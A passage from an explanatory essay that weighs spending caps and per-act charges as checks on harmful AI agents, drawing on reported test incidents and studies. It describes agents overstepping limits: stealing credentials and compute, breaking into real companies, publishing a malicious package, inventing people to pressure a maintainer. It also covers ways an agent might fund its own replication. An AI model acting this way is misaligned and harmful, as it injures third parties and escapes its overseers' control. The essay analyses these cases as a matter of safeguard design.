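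The agents used other people's resources. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, ran programs on a machine someone else had rented from the cloud company Modal, and stored files in a stranger's account with another service. Some tried to open their own accounts, but OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had not seen any succeed. Neither description of the attack mentions a payment by an agent or the cost of running the agents.

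A limit on model use might have had some effect. OpenAI ran the models itself, so it had no outside bill to cap, but it did set how many tokens each agent could use for reasoning, and it gave some agents far more than its customers can get. It found that agents with larger allowances could be more likely to use the message board and join the attack. Smaller allowances might therefore have kept some agents out of the attack, but they would also have made the test a poorer measure of what the models could do. The tasks also mattered, as 93% of those discussed on the board came from the 198 tasks, 22% of the test's 898, that no model has ever solved.

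The allowances also led some agents to seek out others with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances. An agent close to its limit had less to lose. A separate budget for each agent limited how long that agent could work, but the group kept what the agent had learned.

Activity fell sharply on 12 July, after many of the agents' runs ended at the same time, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers don't know why. The loss of computing time may not explain the whole drop, because the agents had also found little at Hugging Face that helped them cheat. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

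On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents brought down an internal OpenAI server that supplied them with software. Because the requests were free, a spending cap could not have slowed this traffic, though a cap on the number of requests could have. The same was true of the status checks that overloaded India's UPI.

For their investigation, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model access, twice the highest monthly cap on Anthropic's standard tiers, to analyse some 1,300 records of agents' work. OpenAI gave them this access and raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Strict limits on model use can therefore hold back the people investigating an attack as well as the agents carrying it out.

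### An agent that looked for money and did without

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins by three of its Claude models. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found six in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected.

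In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded the company was real.

Money came up only in the remaining run. Claude Mythos 5 wanted to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an e-mail address to open an account, and a phone number to get the e-mail address. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried several ways to get money for one, all of which failed. It then found an e-mail provider that didn't ask for a number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Claude used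 credentials from that system to get further into the company's network.

This agent effectively had a budget of zero and still caused harm. A $500 budget would have made its task easier, since it could have bought a phone number for a few dollars. Having no money only delayed it until it found a free substitute. If every e-mail provider had required a paid phone number, the agent might have failed, but many people who can't afford one would also have been unable to get an e-mail account.

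In a later assessment, Anthropic called this the most concerning of its cases. The model's reasoning contained repeated claims that it was in a simulation, but it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet, so its search for a way around the phone number can't be dismissed as behavior within a simulation.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the British government, had a similar experience in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

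The report doesn't mention payments. Accounts on GitHub, the website where much of this took place, are free. If GitHub had charged $5 for each one, an agent that opened four would have paid $20, well within an ordinary daily budget. One agent also left its accounts for others to use, and later agents found them, so several agents could have shared an account for one fee.

| Incident | Harm | Payments by agents | What ended it |
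|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Stolen credentials, code and private data | None described | Many runs ended, then Hugging Face cut off access |
| Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | Stolen credentials and access to a database | None described | Not explained |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | Package ran on 15 systems; further access to one company | Tried to get money and failed | PyPI's security systems removed the package |
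| Research model's scan | One company's application compromised | None described | The model stopped |
| AISI's tests | None found | None described | A maintainer refused the code, and AISI shut down the tests |

AISI ended its tests within an hour of an alert about unusual network traffic, but the agents had been acting outside their task since 25 July, three days before the alert. A payment limit would not have triggered an alert sooner. All of these incidents took place in tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so they show what agents can do without money but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

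### What a harmful act costs

Other harmful acts cost something, because the operator has to pay for the language model. In December 2025 Anthropic published *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, a study of agents that search for flaws in smart contracts. In one experiment, agents using OpenAI's GPT-5 examined 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. They worked on a simulated blockchain, so nobody lost money. Examining the contracts cost $3,476, an average of $1.22 each. The agents found two flaws that a thief could have used to steal $3,694, for a profit of $218.

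A daily spending limit of $500 would have slowed this search to 409 contracts a day, so the agent would have needed a week to examine them all. It would still have found both flaws unless somebody had fixed them first. If model use became five times cheaper, the search would take less than a day and a half under the same limit, and the profit would rise to about $3,000.

Sean Westwood's *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (PNAS, 2025) describes a program that fills in online surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of the questions designed to catch inattentive or automated respondents. Each completed survey cost about five cents, while a human respondent typically earns $1.50. Westwood calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 American election.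 At that price, 52 responses cost $2.60, so a $500 spending cap set by the agent's owner would not prevent this.

Machine-written reports waste open-source maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *Death by a thousand slops*, a 2025 blog post, he estimated that about 20% of the security reports curl had received that year were worthless text from AI systems. About 5% of all the reports described a real vulnerability. Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total.

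Stenberg didn't measure what the reports cost to write. At $25 per million output tokens, a report of 2,000 tokens would cost five cents, leaving aside the cost of any input and reasoning. On that assumption, the limits compare with the harm as follows:

| Act | Cost of each | Number that $500 buys | Harm or burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining a smart contract | $1.22 | 409 | One flaw per 1,425 contracts, worth about $1,847 |
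| Faking a survey response | $0.05 | 10,000 | Between 10 and 52 could change a poll's predicted winner |
| Writing a false security report | $0.05 (assumed) | 10,000 | 1.5 to 12 hours of maintainers' time for each report |

To keep an agent from submitting ten or more fake survey responses a day, its owner would have to cap its daily spending below 50 cents. That cap would also rule out most useful work.

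In two of these cases, cutting off the money coming in may be more effective. Survey companies pay respondents, so they could look for many respondents who share a bank account, much as investigators traced the spam shops through their bank accounts. Curl used to pay rewards for genuine vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to send in unchecked reports. It stopped at the end of January 2026. Neither measure would deter someone who wanted to distort a poll or waste the maintainers' time and didn't care about being paid.

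### Putting a price on e-mail

Another remedy is to charge for each act. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a way to do this for e-mail without using money, in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*. The sender's computer would have to solve a moderately hard puzzle based on the message, the recipient and the time, and the recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. A spammer couldn't reuse a solution for another message or recipient. Someone who sent a few messages a day would hardly notice the extra computing, but someone who sent millions would need many more computers.

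In their 2004 paper *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how hard proof-of-work puzzles for e-mail would have to be to make spam unprofitable for senders who paid for the computing. They also calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to limit spam from hijacked computers, whose owners pay for the electricity. The two answers were similar. Using records from a large internet provider, they found that puzzles this hard would prevent a significant number of legitimate senders from sending their usual amount of mail.

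In a simplified example, a company sends 5,000 invoices a day from one computer. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the puzzle for each message can take no more than about 17 seconds. At that setting, a spammer with 10,000 hijacked computers of the same speed could send 50 million messages a day. Doubling the solving time would cut the spam to 25 million messages a day, but it would also force the company to buy a second computer.

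A tiny charge per message could make spam unprofitable, because the average message earns so little. In *Spamalytics*, a 2008 study, Chris Kanich and colleagues took control of part of a spam network and followed a pharmacy campaign of almost 350 million messages. It led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,732, or less than a thousandth of a cent per message. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per message would have totaled about $3,500 and made the campaign unprofitable. But the messages came from hijacked computers, so the owners of those computers might have been billed instead of the spammers.

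In *Proof of Work Can Work* (2006), Debin Liu and Jean Camp answered Laurie and Clayton by suggesting that senders with bad reputations get harder puzzles than those with good ones. This would help the company with the invoices, but it would also make trusted accounts more valuable to steal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no trouble finding other people's credentials.

Charging for each act works best when the act has to be repeated many times to do harm. If every target of Anthropic's research model had charged one cent per scan, scanning all 9,000 would have cost $90. The message board that OpenAI's agents used contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. At one cent each, they would have cost about $12,000, or about $10 per agent. Mythos 5 needed to publish only one package, and if the price were high enough to deter that, almost no volunteer could afford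 to publish software.

Stenberg considered charging people a fee to submit security reports to curl and refunding it if the report was sound. He expected this to reduce the number of bad reports, but he thought it would be hostile to outsiders in a project that aims to be open. Curl also had no system for handling the payments.

### Charging web crawlers

Websites have begun to try both approaches on crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies and search engines. Anubis, a free program that Xe Iaso released in 2025, makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle like those Dwork and Naor proposed before the site shows the page. When the open-source project GNOME installed it, only about 3% of some 81,000 requests in two and a half hours passed. Most of the rest probably came from crawlers, though some may have come from people whose browsers couldn't run the puzzle. In August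 2025 Codeberg, a site that hosts open-source code, said that AI crawlers had begun solving the puzzles.

In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, announced a scheme that lets site owners charge crawlers for access. *Introducing pay per crawl* explains that the owner sets a price per request and can admit, charge or block each crawler. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay receives HTTP code 402 and the price. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the owner. Crawlers must identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, so that one can't charge its requests to another.

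The scheme began as a private test, and the announcement included no figures on payments or changes in traffic. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told Wired later that year that the company had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots since July. That figure doesn't show how many crawlers would pay.

Pay per crawl, like an e-mail provider's cap on messages, applies even to an agent that has no payment card or runs on its owner's computer. But the price mostly affects heavy users. At one cent a page, a company that collects 100 million pages owes $1 million, while an agent that reads 50 pages to prepare a fraud owes 50 cents.

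### Projects that need money

Some harmful projects are harder to carry out for free. An agent trying to keep running without its owner's consent would need computers for weeks or months. If each copy of the agent needs eight graphics processors, which rent for $2 an hour each, one copy costs $384 a day. An agent that could pay only with a card limited to $500 a day could run one copy but not two. The budget would achieve much of what Peter Denton hopes for, because the harm depends on the agent continuing to pay.

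*RepliBench*, a set of tests published by AISI researchers in 2025, covers many of the skills a model would need to replicate on its own, including obtaining money and computing power, copying a model and keeping the copies running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts at 15 of the 20 types of task, and at 9 of the 20 in their hardest form. The models could rent servers from cloud companies when they had the means to pay, but they struggled with the identity checks that financial companies use. The researchers concluded that none of the models could yet replicate on its own in a realistic setting.

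Newer models are much more capable, so those results may understate what agents can do today. More recently, Mythos 5 failed to get money for a phone number, which suggests that payment can still be an obstacle. But this was only one run, and the model had a free alternative. Without that alternative, it might have tried harder or succeeded.

An agent could also try to earn the money it needs to keep running. On the figures from the smart-contract study, finding a flaw cost $1,738 and brought in $1,847, a profit of $109. That would pay to run one copy in the example for less than seven hours. A single large theft could pay for far more, and the agent could spend the proceeds in stablecoins without going through a card issuer.

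Stealing computing power is a more direct way around a budget. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a machine that a Modal customer was paying for, so only a spending limit on that customer's account could have cut off their access to it. Neither report says how much computing they used or whether the customer had such a limit. A cloud company could also watch for sudden changes in what its customers run, to catch thieves who stay within the victim's budget.

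Human labour is harder to steal, so an agent that needs someone to collect a parcel, assemble equipment or open a bank account will often have to pay. A payment company could block the payment if it recognised the purpose, and a worker who wasn't paid would probably stop working. But the agent in AISI's test invented people to ask the maintainer for the approval it needed, rather than trying to hire him.
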